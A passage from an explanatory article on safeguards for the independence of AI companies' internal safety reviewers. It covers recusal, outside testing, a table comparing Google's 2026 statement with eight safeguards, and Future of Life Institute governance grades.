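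Recusal means reviewers stay out of lobbying and nobody reviews a claim they helped to write. Internal auditors must generally wait 12 months before checking an activity they used to run, and an AI company could apply the same wait to anyone moving from advocacy to review. In a team of 15, recusing three people would remove a fifth of the staff from a case. Legislators would also lose some of their best-informed witnesses. The company could reduce that loss by letting reviewers answer officials' factual questions without a lobbyist in the room.

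Finally, the company can ask outsiders to repeat some of its tests. Outsiders don't depend on the head of policy for promotion, but they may want another contract, and X's treatment of FTI Consulting shows what can happen to those who are critical. A company can also give them too little time, or a model with its strictest filters switched on, and still truthfully say that independent experts tested it. If an industry body or a regulator picked the testers and paid them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, the company would have less influence over them, but it would have to trust testers it didn't choose with an unreleased model.

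A company could adopt recusal, the bonus rule and the dissent memo within weeks, though these would also be the easiest safeguards to ignore quietly. Safeguards that involve directors or outsiders take longer to arrange, but someone outside the policy division would notice if they lapsed.

### Google's assurances, item by item

Google publicly defended the 2026 transfer by saying that by bringing its responsibility teams together, "we're strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products" (quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech). The table compares that statement with the eight safeguards, then gives the nearest commitment Google has made elsewhere.

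| Safeguard | Google's statement on the 2026 move | Nearest commitment elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Direct line to the board | Not mentioned | Competition-compliance staff report to a board committee |
| Board consent to dismiss the head | Not mentioned | Applies to the head of competition compliance |
| Protected budget | Not mentioned | Competition compliance has "sufficient" resources, according to Google |
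| Guaranteed model access | Unverifiable | EU code: adequate access for people who evaluate models |
| Right to publish or record dissent | Not mentioned | Competition-compliance staff can escalate concerns |
| Bonuses not tied to policy outcomes | Not mentioned | EU code: incentives that encourage unbiased assessment |
| Recusal from lobbying | Not mentioned | No close match |
| Outside testing | Not mentioned | Google "may" use outside evaluators; the EU code requires them in many cases |

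Google promised none of the eight safeguards. Model access counts as unverifiable because a stronger "ability to inform safety" might include earlier access to Gemini, or might mean only that the team attends more meetings. A promise to give the team every major model at least 30 days before release would be much easier to check, at least for the reviewers.

It would be unfair to read too much into Google's silence on the other seven safeguards, since it was giving journalists a short statement and companies rarely discuss dismissal procedures in one. The internal email announcing the move may have said more, and some of the safeguards may already exist. But staff had specifically raised independence and access, and Google did not directly address either in its public answer.

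The table's right-hand column is more awkward for the company. According to Google's *EU Digital Markets Act (EU DMA) Compliance Report* (2025), its competition-compliance function reports directly to the Audit and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board. Google can't remove the function's head without the board's approval, and the function is "appropriately informed of decisions" that affect compliance. Google adopted these terms because European law required them. It could offer the head of the AI responsibility team the same terms without moving anyone to another team, and it already has the committee and much of the wording.

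A company could reasonably hesitate to give its head AI reviewer a secure post and access to the board. Competition compliance staff can check conduct against a legal text, whereas the reviewer would be pressing judgements about which reasonable people disagree. Some executives would see that as giving one employee's opinions too much weight. But the safeguard would only let the directors hear the reviewer's argument, and the decision would remain with them.

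### Outside grades for governance

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the main developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a grade in the D range. The July 2025 edition gave Anthropic the best mark for governance and accountability, and reported that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

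Those governance marks depended heavily on a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Both matter to a reviewer who is thinking of going public, but you can't tell from either who decides that reviewer's promotion. Anthropic earned its high mark in July 2025 while its red team was still part of the division that lobbied. The panel works largely from what companies publish or tell it, so it can't give much credit for safeguards they don't disclose. Google could help its case by publishing the AI responsibility team's reporting line and the name of whoever can overrule its findings.
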